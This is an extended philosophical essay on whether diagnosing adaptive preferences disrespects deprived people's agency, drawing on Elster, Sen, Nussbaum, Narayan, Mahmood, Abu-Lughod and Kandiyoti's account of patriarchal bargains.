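# Does Diagnosing Adaptive Preferences Disrespect the Agency of the Deprived?

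## What is an adaptive preference, and why diagnose one?

A person has an adaptive preference when they come to prefer an available option because they lack others. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), gives the example of Jayamma, an Indian brick-kiln worker who earned less than the men for heavier work and did not protest. Nussbaum sees Jayamma's acquiescence as partly an effect of injustice, so it is a poor reason to leave her wage unchanged. Critics reply that a poor woman who avoids a fight she cannot win may be choosing sensibly, and that attributing her acquiescence to oppression treats her as a dupe.

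Jayamma may have been making a constrained choice, taking the best of a poor set of options while still preferring something outside it. Or she may have had a deformed preference, one that deprivation had changed for the worse, so that she would refuse a better option, or be slow to take it, if one appeared. An observer at the kiln would see the same behaviour either way. A diagnosis is an outsider's judgement that someone's preference is adaptive and should therefore count for less or be changed. The word "adaptive" does not settle whether anything is wrong with the preference, and theories differ on that.

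### The fox and the grapes

The term comes from the social theorist Jon Elster, whose *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes up the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and declares them sour. Elster used the fable to raise a problem for utilitarians who hold that a society should choose whatever best satisfies people's wants. If the fox thinks the grapes are sour, these utilitarians have to say that he loses nothing when someone keeps him away from them. But the fox thinks they are sour only because he is convinced he will never have them. In the chapter "Sour grapes", Elster concludes that it is then difficult to use the fox's preferences to justify keeping the grapes from him.

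Elster finds the change suspect because the fox never decides to want less. Instead, a blind causal mechanism works "behind his back" and brings his desires into line with what he can get, as the philosopher Richard Holton explains in a preface to the 2016 edition. A Stoic or a Buddhist who sets out to want only what the world offers may end up wanting exactly what the fox wants, but Elster does not call those desires adaptive, because the person deliberately planned their own character.

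Elster also excluded learning and desires that another person deliberately plants. Someone who has learned from experience what she likes is unlikely to go back, whereas someone with adaptive preferences likes the city while living in the city and the country while living in the country. He also offered a test: if I want to do something, and am free to do it and free not to, then necessity cannot have shaped my want. The test can rule out an adaptive preference but can't establish one, because someone with no alternatives might have wanted the same thing with plenty of them.

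Holton finds two separate complaints against utilitarianism here. If desires adapt without limit, any policy will end up satisfying them, so the instruction to satisfy desires gives no guidance. Satisfying an adapted desire also doesn't seem good enough, since the fox would have been better off with the grapes.

### Why Sen and Nussbaum took up the idea

The economist Amartya Sen and Nussbaum extended the worry to poverty and the position of women. They reasoned that if policy follows what people say they want, those who expect little will ask for little and get little. In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) argued against economists who judge how well a person lives by her happiness or by the fulfilment of her desires. Religion, propaganda or custom may make a man content though he is poor, overworked and ill, but Sen did not think anyone could believe that he was therefore doing well.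 Sen thought desire was no better as a measure, because it takes some courage to desire things, and the downtrodden do not dare to want what luckier people want "with easy confidence". He accepted that one can compare how strongly two people desire things, but objected that the comparison is biased against whoever has less hope.

Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, applied this to families. Some anthropological writing had suggested that a typical rural Indian woman, if asked about her own welfare, would find the question unintelligible or would answer it for her family. Sen thought it a serious error to infer from an absence of protest that there was no inequality, since acute inequalities often survive "by making allies out of the deprived". But he also grants, as critics of diagnosis could point out, that it makes good sense for a person who sees no prospect of change to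 take pleasure in small mercies and trim her desires to what looks feasible, because this spares her disappointment. So Sen's deprived person need not be irrational, even though her contentment is a poor measure of how well she lives.

Nussbaum's main interest was in the basic principles that every nation's constitution should secure. She sought a position between subjective welfarism and what she calls platonism. Subjective welfarism puts all existing preferences on a par, and she objected that this makes radical criticism of unjust institutions impossible. If Jayamma has accepted her wage, for example, a subjective welfarist has no grounds for calling it unjust. Platonism treats people's wants as irrelevant to what is good for them, and Nussbaum thought it gave too little weight to what people have learned from their own lives. Her own standard is a list of central capabilities, meaning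 real opportunities to do or be something valuable, whether or not the person uses them. She also adopted an argument from the legal theorist Cass Sunstein that laws and institutions shape what people want, so a government that chooses laws by consulting those wants is relying on preferences that its earlier laws partly produced.

Economists already had a milder remedy, which was to correct people's preferences for ignorance and bad reasoning. John Harsanyi, whose version Nussbaum examines, held that a person's own wants are the final criterion of what is good for her, but he meant her "true" preferences, the ones she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Nussbaum asks what that last condition includes. A woman terrified of her husband is presumably not in such a state, and neither is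 a woman who has long thought of herself as worth little. But Nussbaum argues that an economist who makes freedom from fear and a sense of one's own dignity part of the procedure has brought in a view about what people are owed. This seems to be a good objection to the claim that the procedure is neutral, but it is less clear that it is an objection to letting the woman rank the options herself once she is no longer afraid.

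### Vasanti, Jayamma and the women of Andhra Pradesh

Vasanti lived in Ahmedabad, in the Indian state of Gujarat. Her husband gambled and drank away the household money, then got a vasectomy for the cash the government paid, as Nussbaum recounts in The Nation's *What Makes Life Good?* He was also violent, and Vasanti stayed for years. As the abuse got worse, she went back to her own family, according to a lecture by Nussbaum (2012). She lived in her brothers' shop and earned a small income there, using one of her late father's old machines to make eyeholes for the hooks on sari tops. Her brothers lent her the money for another machine. Later she spent much of her time helping other battered women report their cases to the police.

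While she was still in the marriage, Vasanti seems to have thought the abuse was painful and bad, but part of a woman's lot. She had no sense that her husband was violating her rights. Nussbaum says that something is wrong with a preference ("if that's what we should call it") to put up with abuse.

Jayamma fiercely defended her bodily integrity but was acquiescent about money. The kiln denied women promotion and equal pay, and at home her husband spent his earnings on himself while she supported the children and did all the housework. According to Nussbaum, she did not think any of this was wrong, but accepted it as how things were and spent no time yearning for something else.

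The last case concerns a group of women whom Nussbaum met in the desert outside Mahabubnagar, in Andhra Pradesh. They had been severely malnourished, and their village had no reliable clean water, but they had not thought of themselves as malnourished or of their surroundings as unhealthy. After the government ran a consciousness-raising programme, they began to protest to the local authorities for clean water, electricity and a visiting health worker. They also kept flies off the food and washed more often. When Nussbaum asked about the biggest change, they answered at once, "We are cleaner now", and they would not have gone back. Nussbaum describes their earlier state of mind in retrospect, and she hedges by writing that they "apparently" felt no anger.

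Nussbaum considers Vasanti's adaptation the shallowest of the three, because Vasanti wanted the violence to stop all along. Jayamma and the village women first had to see their situation as bad, and then to see themselves as citizens with a right to a better one. Other philosophers have since reinterpreted all three cases as ordinary rational choices among bad options.

### Choice, preference, desire and belief

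These readings are hard to judge without separating some things that the word "preference" tends to cover. A person makes a choice when she takes one of the options open to her. A preference is a ranking, and it can include options she cannot take. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, treat it as a mental state that compares two alternatives and helps to cause the choice between them. Many economists have favoured treating talk of preferences as only shorthand for behaviour, so that to strictly prefer A to B is never to choose B when A is also available.

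The difference matters a good deal here. Write A ≻ B for "she strictly prefers A to B", and imagine a woman who can either stay with a violent husband or leave with no income. She stays. Her ranking might be

a safe home of her own ≻ staying ≻ leaving with no income

or it might be

staying ≻ a safe home of her own ≻ leaving with no income.

Both rankings produce the same choice because the safe home was never available. She is making a constrained choice if she holds the upper ranking, but may have a deformed preference if she holds the lower one and deprivation moved staying to the top. To find out which ranking she holds, an observer has to ask her or offer her the home. On the thinner notion of preference, there is nothing to find out until somebody makes the offer. Vasanti wanted the violence to end, so she seems much closer to the upper ranking.

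A felt desire is a pull towards a thing, and people can lose that pull without changing how they rank their options. Sen saw nothing perplexing in someone who still values a thing but has learned to be happy without it. He thought that poor people may not desire what they cannot afford because they lack hope, not because they fail to value it. So Nussbaum's report that Jayamma did not yearn for another way of life is evidence about Jayamma's desires, but it does not settle whether she would have ranked equal pay above unequal pay. The fact that she did not see her wage as a wrong does not settle this either, since a person can want more money without thinking that anyone has done an injustice.

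Deprivation can also shape people's beliefs, especially about what is possible. Holton points out that the fable fits Elster's idea slightly badly because the fox wrongly believes that the grapes are sour. If he had merely stopped wanting them, he would have made no mistake. The women in Andhra Pradesh may always have ranked health above sickness and simply not known that they were malnourished. Nussbaum makes a similar point about the economist Gary Becker's observation that women and minorities often get too little education because they have grown up believing that they cannot do what others do. Such a woman still prefers a flourishing life, but false beliefs have distorted her more specific preferences, so that she wants little schooling. These beliefs can change fast. Lila Datania, a vegetable seller in Ahmedabad, made videos of women like herself doing new things, and reported that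 poor women who watched them came away thinking they could learn to do such things too.

### Two ways of defining the term

Elster's definition covers how a person came to have a preference, but not whether what she prefers is good for her. Nussbaum thought this was too broad. A child who gives up wishing to fly like a bird and a short man who gives up on professional basketball both adapt as the fox did with the grapes, but neither change is cause for regret. She argued that explaining why feudal peasants who stopped hoping for equality are different requires an account of what people have a right to. Ingrid Robeyns, in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, contrasts Elster's approach with definitions that refer to an objective standard of living well, such as those of Nussbaum and the philosopher Serene Khader. Khader's definition depends partly on whether the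 preference is consistent with the person's basic flourishing. Definitions that use an objective standard exclude the short man's case, but they require whoever makes the diagnosis to apply a standard of the good life that the person herself may not share.

### What a diagnosis is for

One use of the diagnosis is to discount what people say in surveys. In 1944, the year after famine struck Bengal, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed an area near Calcutta. Of the widowers, 45.6% rated their health as "ill" or "indifferent". Only 2.5% of the widows did, and none chose "indifferent". Yet widows in India tend to be badly off in both health and nutrition. Sen, whose discussion Nussbaum reports, concluded that quiet acceptance of deprivation had muted the widows' dissatisfaction. That may be so, but they may also have thought their ailments too ordinary to mention, or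 seen no point in complaining to an interviewer. A researcher who only wants to know how healthy the widows were hardly needs to choose between these explanations. Their answers are a poor measure of health on any of them, so the researcher can discount the answers without any view about what the widows preferred.

Surveys can also provide evidence of adaptation, at least across groups. Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt's analysis of the 1970 British Cohort Study, in which past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who could have stayed in full-time education chose to do so. This pattern does not show which school-leavers would have left even without that deprivation. Robeyns also quotes David Clark's judgement, from development studies, that the available evidence gives the adaptation argument only limited support.

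A second use of the diagnosis is to justify a programme that nobody asked for, as in Andhra Pradesh, where there was no demand for clean water before the officials arrived. Nussbaum relies on the fact that the women endorsed the change afterwards. That is some reassurance, but a programme that sets out to change what people want is likely to get some approval from the people whose wants it has changed.

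The diagnosis could also justify a ban. A legislature might forbid kilns to hire women below a certain wage, even women who tell inspectors they would rather have the bad job than none. Nussbaum's proposal in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001) is gentler, at least in aim, because it makes capability the political goal and lets each woman decide whether to use it. A wrong diagnosis can do more harm when it justifies a ban than in its other uses. If a researcher wrongly discounts an answer, a table of figures is off, and a woman who has no use for a health visitor can usually ignore her. But if Jayamma was making a constrained choice after all, and the kiln responds to the law by hiring only men, the legislature has taken away her best option.

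## Why would the diagnosis be disrespectful?

The charge of disrespect doesn't depend on the wage law harming Jayamma, for example by putting her out of work. Suppose the law worked, and the kiln began to pay her as much as the men. A critic could still object to the officials' reasoning if they had dismissed her acceptance of the old wage because they thought oppression had distorted her thinking. They would have treated her as someone whose view of her own life they didn't need to answer.

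### Four complaints

Critics who make the charge tend to treat several complaints as one. One complaint is that outsiders misdescribe people by mistaking a strategy for a damaged preference. If Jayamma kept quiet because the kiln would have dismissed her for protesting, an observer who says she had come to accept her wage is wrong about her. Another is that the diagnosis discredits the person diagnosed. Once an outsider has attributed a woman's preference to deprivation, anything she says in its defence can look like a further symptom, and there seems to be little point in asking her.

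Some critics are more troubled that the diagnosis is insulting, because the outsider ranks the woman's reason below his own. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) reports a similar worry that treating people's strongly held preferences as unreliable calls their rationality into question. Others complain that the diagnosis is selective, because researchers and officials apply it to poor women and foreigners but not to the compromises in their own marriages and careers.

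These complaints can come apart. An accurate diagnosis may still be selective. A researcher who discounts what the Bengal widows said about their health gives their answers less weight, but he needn't think the widows any less rational than he is. Put as an argument, the charge runs roughly like this:

1. Many of the people whom outsiders diagnose know what is wrong with their options and are choosing among them for good reasons. (Misdescription)
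2. An outsider who makes the diagnosis gives less weight to what such a person says about her life than he would give to someone better off. (Discrediting)
3. His ground for doing so is that deprivation has impaired her judgement and not his. (Insult)
4. He makes similar compromises with the norms of his own society and does not diagnose himself. (Selectivity)
5. It is disrespectful to rank someone's judgement below one's own without good grounds, or on grounds one would not apply to oneself.
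6. So outsiders who diagnose adaptive preferences often disrespect the people they diagnose.

Premise 5 is the moral principle that turns the complaints in the other premises into a charge of disrespect. A critic can apply it by arguing either from premise 1 that the outsider has no good grounds for his diagnosis, since the woman was choosing sensibly all along, or from premise 4 that he would not apply his grounds to himself. If a particular woman's preference really is deformed, the critic has to rely on premise 4.

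Aid work provides examples of premise 2. In *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, Khader imagines a teenage girl who agrees to a marriage her parents propose because it offers some security, while girls who finish school can't get decent jobs. An agency that has decided the girl isn't governing her own choices has little reason to find out why she is leaving school. Khader says policymakers have ignored girls who blame early marriage on poor economic prospects, and have tried to raise the girls' educational aspirations instead. In other cases the problem is violence at school, and a programme that keeps a girl there could seriously harm her.

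### The prisoner and the dupe

In *Minds of Their Own*, the philosopher Uma Narayan (2002) makes the fullest case for premise 1. She thinks two imaginary women recur in Western feminists' discussions of women elsewhere. The prisoner of patriarchy complies only because others force her, while the dupe of patriarchy complies because she fully accepts the norms that subordinate her. Narayan sees an "imperialism of the imagination" in both. An observer who imagines the prisoner assumes the other woman reacts exactly as the observer would, and one who imagines the dupe assumes she is completely different. Neither observer expects women in the same place to disagree with one another, or one woman to like some parts of a custom and dislike others.

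Narayan's main evidence concerns the Pirzada, a Muslim community in India whose women live in purdah (seclusion from unrelated men) and wear the burqa. The way these women talk about these customs shows that they aren't dupes. They complain that the burqa makes them giddy and faint in hot weather, and that they can't see properly in it and trip into drains. They joke that it makes them look like water buffaloes. They also know that purdah has limited their schooling and kept them from shopping or visiting relatives, and they call themselves "frogs in a well" because they hear so little of what goes on around them.

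But the women are not prisoners either, since they have their own reasons for wearing the burqa. Many would feel uncomfortable in public without it and regard it as part of who they are. Some point out that a woman in a hurry can put it on over her old housework clothes, or that she can tell her husband she is going to the bazaar and go to the cinema with a friend, because he won't recognize her even if he passes her in the street. The women also want the approval of their family elders and a good name in the community.

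Narayan describes such a woman as choosing a "bundle of elements", some of which she wants and some of which she doesn't. She lacks the power to take the bundle apart and keep only the good elements. Take a woman who cares about her elders' respect and dislikes the burqa. Her ranking might be

respect without the burqa ≻ respect with the burqa ≻ no burqa and no respect.

She can't have the first of these, because she can't change by herself what her elders expect, so she takes the second. Her choice is constrained in the same way as that of the woman who stays with a violent husband because she has no safe home to go to. A Pirzada woman who values the burqa for its own sake has a different bundle, and might only want to be rid of the heat. Narayan calls choices of this kind "bargaining with patriarchy", a phrase she borrows from the sociologist Deniz Kandiyoti. She also observes that people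 everywhere get much of what they want in mixed bundles, so putting up with one thing for the sake of another isn't peculiar to the Pirzada. She asks feminists to recognize both that the custom constrains women's choices and that women are still choosing.

This is good evidence that the dupe is a fiction, at least among the Pirzada, but weaker evidence against milder diagnoses. Narayan defines the dupe as someone who completely endorses her culture's norms, so one sincere complaint is enough to show that a woman isn't one. But adaptation can be partial. A woman who laughs at how she looks in a burqa might still have stopped wanting the schooling she missed. Vasanti wasn't a dupe, because she hated her husband's violence, but she also thought it was part of a woman's lot, which gave Nussbaum some reason to think she had adapted.

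The Pirzada women's jokes also suggest that an outsider could easily misdescribe the women. Nussbaum notes that oppressed women often say one thing in front of their oppressors and another to people they trust, or reveal their views through covert actions. An official who asked women door to door whether they approved of the burqa might never have heard about the water buffaloes or the cinema.

### Make-up and other compromises at home

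Narayan compares wearing make-up to veiling, since women may go along with either for mixed reasons. The comparison supports the complaint that the diagnosis is applied selectively. A Western professional may find make-up tedious, suspect that her colleagues would think less of her without it, and also enjoy how she looks in it. Few people would conclude that patriarchy controls her thinking.

A woman who goes without make-up is usually penalised less than a Pirzada woman who goes without a burqa, but this difference doesn't support the diagnosis. A heavy penalty may be enough to explain why a woman complies. If the penalty is light, there must be another explanation, such as that she likes the practice or has internalised the norm behind it. So an observer looking for internalised norms has at least as much reason to look among his own colleagues who wear make-up as among Pirzada women who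 wear burqas.

Narayan suggests something similar: people may see their situation more clearly where oppression is blatant than where it is subtle. Many women she knew in India came under strong pressure to accept arranged marriages. In her judgement, some of those who gave in had a realistic idea of what they were agreeing to and why. If she is right, the outsider in premise 3 may have the ranking backwards. However, her evidence is only her acquaintance with these women, and she makes the claim about only some of them. Blatant oppression can also begin in childhood and keep a girl out of school, which is unlikely to help her see the alternatives more clearly.

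### The quarrel over false consciousness

Marxists and feminists were arguing about similar diagnoses long before Elster wrote about the fox. In a July 1893 letter to the German communist Franz Mehring, published in *Marx-Engels Correspondence 1893*, Friedrich Engels used the phrase "false consciousness" to describe how a "so-called thinker" produces ideology. The thinker reasons consciously but does not know the real motives that drive him, so he imagines false ones. Engels was criticizing people who produce ideas for a living, and it was only later that Marxists commonly applied the phrase to workers who failed to see their own interests.

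Marx never used the term "false consciousness", as Liberation School, a Marxist education site, points out. In *The Real World of Ideology*, the philosopher Joe McCarney (1980) further argues that Marx was concerned with the role ideas play in the class struggle, and that nothing in his notion of ideology implies that people who hold an ideology are thinking badly. McCarney acknowledges that an established tradition of commentary reads Marx differently, and that tradition shaped the later quarrel. Nussbaum, for instance, counts Marx among the most influential developers of the idea of false consciousness, and finds his influence in the consciousness-raising programmes that feminists have run in India and the West.

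By 1969 the issue had split the American women's liberation movement. Many groups held that women submitted because their upbringing had trained or programmed them to. Redstockings, a radical feminist group founded in New York that year, rejected this in its manifesto, which attributed women's submission to "continual, daily pressure from men", not to brainwashing, stupidity or mental illness. In *Consequences of the Conditioning Line*, Barbara Leon later recalled that Redstockings saw what other groups called submissive behaviour as something women did while they were still struggling individually.

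Redstockings had a practical reason to care which explanation was right. If conditioning keeps women down, then women have to change, and a movement will spend its time on their psychology. Redstockings wanted men to change instead. Their argument anticipates the complaints about both misdescription and insult. It came from women talking about themselves and their neighbours, so the charge did not begin as a defence of foreign cultures. As a general account, though, "daily pressure" doesn't explain why some people go on complying when nobody is there to press them, or why they teach their daughters to comply.

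### Agency without resistance

From the 1970s, scholars uneasy about false consciousness began looking for ways women resisted. The anthropologist Janice Boddy studied a healing cult in a village in northern Sudan and concluded that the women in it were setting limits to male domination, perhaps without knowing it. Saba Mahmood (2001), in *Feminist Theory, Embodiment, and the Docile Agent*, credits this work with correcting a picture of Arab and Muslim women as passive. But she thinks these scholars assumed that everyone wants to be free from subordination. On that assumption, a woman counts as an agent only to the extent that she resists.

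Mahmood had spent two years in Cairo with a movement of women who met in mosques to teach one another scripture and pious habits. They were trying to become modest, patient and shy. One of them, an outspoken woman called Amal, had thought it would be hypocritical to act shy when she did not feel shy. After reading a verse of the Quran, she decided that shyness was a good deed and that she could develop it by acting shy until her "inside" learned to be shy too. Her friend Nama compared this to wearing the veil, which embarrasses a woman at first, but in time she feels uncomfortable without it.

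Mahmood proposes that agency is a capacity for action, and that relations of subordination can create it. Her analogy is a virtuoso pianist who can play as she does only because she submitted to painful practice and to the authority of her teachers. Amal's efforts to become shy are likewise something she does, and they require a good deal of discipline.

Narayan also defends women's agency, but she finds it in women like the Pirzada who slips off to the cinema. This woman gets something she wants out of a custom she partly dislikes, and she might well drop the parts she dislikes if she could. Amal wants to become what the norm requires, not to get round it, so a longer talk with a sympathetic interviewer would not reveal a hidden complaint. A defender of diagnosis could accept everything Narayan says about the Pirzada woman and still think that Amal has internalised her subordination. Mahmood's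 argument is stronger because it is meant to cover Amal as well.

Mahmood also shows that scholars can discredit women by portraying them as too shrewd. Several studies of urban Egypt explained veiling by its benefits, such as less harassment on public transport or lower spending on clothes. In one, most of the women interviewed gave piety as their main reason, but the researcher concluded that their real motives were social and economic. This objection does not apply to Narayan, because she reports advantages that the Pirzada women pointed out themselves. But insisting that a deprived woman must be bargaining, whatever she says, disregards her own account as much as calling her a dupe does.

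An observer can also be misled by silence. Nadia, a schoolteacher who had married at 34, told Mahmood that Egyptians treat an unmarried woman as if she had a disease, and blame her for being single although she can't propose to a man. She thought this unjust. Yet she recommended *sabr*, which means bearing hardship without complaint, and she practised it because she thought it right before God, whether or not it made her life easier. Sana, a single, secular professional in her thirties, described the problem in much the same way, but she thought *sabr* was passive and she relied on self-esteem instead. Neither woman could reform the marriage customs. An outsider who took Nadia's patience as a sign that she saw nothing wrong would have misread her.

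The anthropologist Lila Abu-Lughod, in *Do Muslim Women Really Need Saving?* (2002), likewise warns against treating the veil as a sign that a woman lacks agency. She had lived among the Awlad 'Ali, a Bedouin community in Egypt, whose women decide for themselves when to cover their faces. They do so for older men they respect, but not for younger men or foreigners. In a 2006 essay, Abu-Lughod adds that Bedouin girls often fought particular marriages without ever objecting to arranged marriage itself. One woman, whose husband had just taken a third wife, told her she wasn't jealous but was angry that he was treating his wives unequally. Abu-Lughod says explicitly that she isn't describing false consciousness. She thinks these women have a keen sense of justice and apply a different standard from hers.

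She also tests for selectivity by imagining Americans today talking about "saving" African American or working-class women. Most people would immediately recognise this as patronising. Lord Cromer, who ran Egypt for the British, is a worse precedent. He deplored the veil as a sign of women's oppression, but gave no support to Egyptian women's education and opposed votes for women in Britain.

If subordination can create agency, as the broader notion holds, then a person with a deformed preference has agency too, and finding agency in someone does not show that her preference isn't deformed. Another objection is that the pianist chose to study, whereas a girl whose family brings her up to be modest did not choose her training. This objection does not fit Amal well, because neither she nor her friends came from devout families, and some of them had to fight their relatives to become devout.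 Elster would not have called Amal's shyness an adaptive preference, since she set out to acquire it, much as his Stoic sets out to want less.

Mahmood has little doubt that the rule requiring women to veil rests on gender inequality, and she accepts that outsiders may judge practices they find objectionable. But she demands that they first find out what those practices mean to the people who value them.

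### Nussbaum's reply

Nussbaum writes that opponents of feminism ask who feminists are to tell real women what is good for them, and whether they are just brainwashing women who already had ideas of their own. She thinks the association with Marx makes the feminist critique sound more sinister than it is, because liberals had the same idea. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), John Stuart Mill argued that men wanted willing slaves, and so had used the whole of education to teach women that their ideal of character was submission. If that is even partly true, someone who takes women's stated wants at face value partly defers to the men who shaped those wants. Nussbaum adds that tradition and intimidation can weaken people's desire for basic liberties, so refusing to criticise what people want may sound democratic but serve democracy badly.

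Nussbaum answers the charge that the diagnosis is a colonial insult by citing Jawaharlal Nehru. The future prime minister of India wrote from a British prison that his countrymen had "developed the mentality of a good country-house servant" and had come to accept British rule as natural. Nussbaum infers that recognising an adapted preference can be the start of a search for independence. Nehru's example shows that the diagnosis need not come from the coloniser. But Nehru wrote "we, or most of us", and someone who says that he too had learned to expect too little isn't ranking anyone below himself. That is harder to say of a foreign philosopher, and perhaps even of Nehru, who had been to Harrow and Cambridge and was in some ways an outsider to most of the people he was describing.

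Nussbaum's more general reply is about what respect requires. Subjective welfarists start from respect for persons and assume that it amounts to respect for their preferences. Nussbaum also starts from respect for persons, but she rejects that assumption. She also thinks platonists are disrespectful, because they ignore desire, which she regards as an intelligent part of a person. So she gives people's wants a limited role in justifying her list of capabilities. For example, she once treated property as a mere instrument, partly because American libertarians talked about it so much. She gave property rights a much more prominent place after hearing how badly women in India wanted land in their own names.

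The charge of paternalism still seems to apply to Nussbaum, since she allows only desires formed under suitable conditions to help justify the list. She replies by separating the choice of basic principles from the choices people make under them. A state can refuse to impose a religion on anyone while requiring everyone to respect freedom of conscience. In the same way, a constitution can guarantee women certain opportunities whether or not they asked for them, and leave each woman free to ignore them, even for reasons Nussbaum would think mistaken. She mentions Hamida Khala, a traditional Muslim woman in Pakistan who regretted giving up the veil and in some respects wished to return to it. But when a political lobby asked Khala to help make veiling compulsory, she vehemently opposed the idea.

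This is a good reply on behalf of women like Amal, who could go on veiling under Nussbaum's principles, but it doesn't answer the complaint about discrediting. Nussbaum says a habitual preference *not* to have something on the list will not count when a society chooses its principles, while an equally habitual preference to have it will. Since both come from habit, she must be judging them by what they are preferences for. She therefore doesn't have to rank one woman's reasoning above another's. But if a woman sincerely argues that wives should not own land, her preference will have no weight, however carefully she has thought about it.

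### Does the charge refute the concept?

The complaint about misdescription can't refute the idea of deformed preferences. A critic who says that an official mistook a woman's constrained choice for a deformed preference is herself relying on the distinction between the two. She can still show that officials often make this mistake. Khader adds that it is difficult in practice to tell whether someone has internalised a norm or is only acting on it, especially across differences of culture and power. If such errors are common enough, outsiders should make few diagnoses, even if deformed preferences exist.

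Discrediting is more closely tied to the concept of diagnosis, since a diagnosis by definition gives a preference less weight or marks it as something to change. But an official can give Jayamma's preference less weight without doubting her word. He can believe everything she tells him about the kiln, her husband and her reasons for keeping quiet, and still deny that her acceptance justifies the wage. The owner owes her equal pay whether or not she asks for it. Officials go wrong when they move from judging that her acceptance doesn't settle what the kiln owes her to judging that she can't tell them much about her life. Miranda Fricker's theory of testimonial injustice deals with the second judgement.

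Whether the diagnosis is an insult depends on what the outsider thinks has gone wrong. According to *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey of lay opinion about a case of domestic violence, one class of theories treats women who accept abuse as irrational, lacking in autonomy or untrue to their own identity. Premise 3 fairly describes anyone who applies these theories, but not Sen, who thought it sensible for a person without prospects to limit her desires. Khader asks why a girl who has absorbed the belief that women shouldn't earn money should count as less autonomous than a boy who has absorbed the belief that he should earn it because he is a boy. Both have had an ordinary upbringing. An outsider could say that the girl's belief is false and bad for her without claiming that her mind works worse than the boy's. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's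 Empowerment*, Khader still wants public institutions to intervene in response to some adaptive preferences, by deliberating with the women who have them.

Selective diagnosis is the fault of the people who make the diagnoses, and they could correct it by diagnosing privileged people too. Nothing in the concept limits it to the poor. Nussbaum suggests that privileged people may grow so used to care that they complain unusually loudly when it stops, which could be one reason why the Bengal widowers rated their health so badly. She also writes of the adaptive preferences of men who can't imagine living with an equal. But her only example from her own life is a childhood wish to be the best opera singer in the world, which she gave up without regret. A philosopher would be more convincing if she diagnosed her own adaptation to an unjust arrangement.

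Mahmood raises the deepest objection to the concept. *Beyond Adaptive Preferences* (2021) points out that the usual view of women's complicity in their own subordination assumes that people naturally move towards flourishing and away from subordination unless something imposed on them gets in the way. Mahmood denies that anyone may assume this in advance. Her denial does little damage to Elster's definition, but it matters a good deal for definitions that rely on an objective standard of living well. Nussbaum hopes to justify her standard by showing that people from many cultures would agree on her list if they were free from intimidation and hierarchy and could reflect critically on their traditions. But Amal learned to be shy within a religious hierarchy whose authority she accepts. If Nussbaum sets aside Amal's opinion for that reason, the agreement she finds will partly reflect whom she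 chose to ask.

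## What does "bargaining with patriarchy" mean?

Narayan took the phrase "bargaining with patriarchy" from Kandiyoti's (1988) article of that name, which is about why women in some societies resist male control openly, while women in others go along with it and even defend it. Kandiyoti explained the difference by the rules each group of women lives under. She thought feminists used "patriarchy" so broadly that it hid how differently men dominate women from one place to another. She proposed looking at how women cope with the rules in a given society to find out what those rules are.

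Kandiyoti called each set of rules a patriarchal bargain. The bargain belongs to a whole society and is in force before any particular bride arrives. The bride trades compliance for security on terms she didn't set, though people can contest those terms and they change over time. Kandiyoti compared two of these bargains as ideal types, or deliberately simplified models, and offered them only as a sketch.

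### Open resistance in sub-Saharan Africa

Kandiyoti had done research in Turkey, and reading about farming projects in Africa gave her a culture shock. Planners gave supplies and credit to men and assumed that husbands could call on their wives' unpaid labour, but many wives refused. In the Mwea rice settlement in Kenya, women had no access to plots of their own and no control over what the men earned, and wives commonly deserted their husbands.

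Women in the Gambia had long grown rice in tidal swamps and controlled their own crops. When a new scheme gave irrigated land only to men, the women did not, by custom, have to work on it for nothing. A man who wanted his wife's labour had to pay her wages or lend her an irrigated plot. In the rainy season, when the women could grow their own swamp rice, the men had to wait for days when their wives weren't in their own fields.

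These wives had little reason to give up their independence. Under this bargain a man may have several wives and usually does little to support any of them. A wife is mainly responsible for feeding herself and her children and paying for their schooling. If she worked full time in her husband's fields, she would lose her own income and could not count on a share of his.

People also responded when the terms of the bargain changed. Yoruba women in Lagos welcomed Christian marriage, although it made them more dependent, because they expected more protection from it. In Zambia, men resisted a modern form of marriage that gave them greater obligations to their wives and children.

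### Classic patriarchy

The other bargain, which Kandiyoti calls classic patriarchy, is clearest in North Africa, the Muslim Middle East, India and China. It occurs under Islam, Hinduism and Confucianism. Kabeer, in *Subordination and Struggle*, places Bangladesh in the same belt and observes that Islam can be only part of the explanation, since some societies in the belt aren't Muslim.

A girl marries very young and moves into a household headed by her husband's father. She is subordinate to all the men there and to the older women, especially her mother-in-law. She normally has no claim on her own father's property. In Muslim communities she may have inheritance rights, but if she pressed them she would lose the favour of her brothers, who are the only people she can turn to if her husband divorces her or treats her badly. (Vasanti depended on her brothers in this way when she left her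 violent husband.) The bride can establish herself in her new family only by having sons.

When the sons marry, she becomes the mother-in-law. She has authority over younger women and the use of their labour, and her sons will support her in old age. She therefore has reason to discourage romance between a son and his wife, because her security depends on his putting his mother first.

A rough formula shows why compliance can pay. Let C be what the years as a junior wife cost a woman, B what the years as a mother-in-law are worth to her, and p her chance of getting that far with a loyal son. She does better to comply than to defy the rules if

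pB − C > L

where L is what her life would be worth if she defied them. For a woman with no land, no income and no family behind her, L is so low that compliance can pay even when C is large and p is far from certain. A Gambian wife with her own swamp rice has a higher L, and her husband offers her a smaller B. So the two women may behave very differently even though they want much the same things.

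Some women endured C but never received B, because they were infertile, or their sons died or turned out ungrateful. Kandiyoti says people saw these women as merely unlucky, and their misfortunes did not discredit the system.

Women also lost earnings by complying. Kandiyoti cites a study of lacemakers in Narsapur, India, who produced for the world market but believed they could not work outside the house. A family's standing depends partly on keeping its women at home, so women will often stay there even when it makes them poorer. Staying at home also makes them easier for employers to exploit.

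### When the bargain breaks down

Under classic patriarchy, men's authority rests on property, but only custom obliges them to look after women. A son who expects to inherit land has reason to stay and obey his father. If there is no land, he can leave earlier and take his wife with him. A poor man may also be unable to support his female relatives, even though custom requires it. In one part of Bangladesh that Kandiyoti discusses, almost a third of the widows headed their own households and lived on very low and uncertain wages.

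A young bride gains something from this breakdown. She loses the prospect of authority over her own daughters-in-law, but she escapes her mother-in-law and avoids much of the hardship of a bride's early years. A woman in her forties or fifties has already endured that hardship, and nothing can undo it. Kandiyoti calls this a "genuine personal tragedy" for the generation caught in between.

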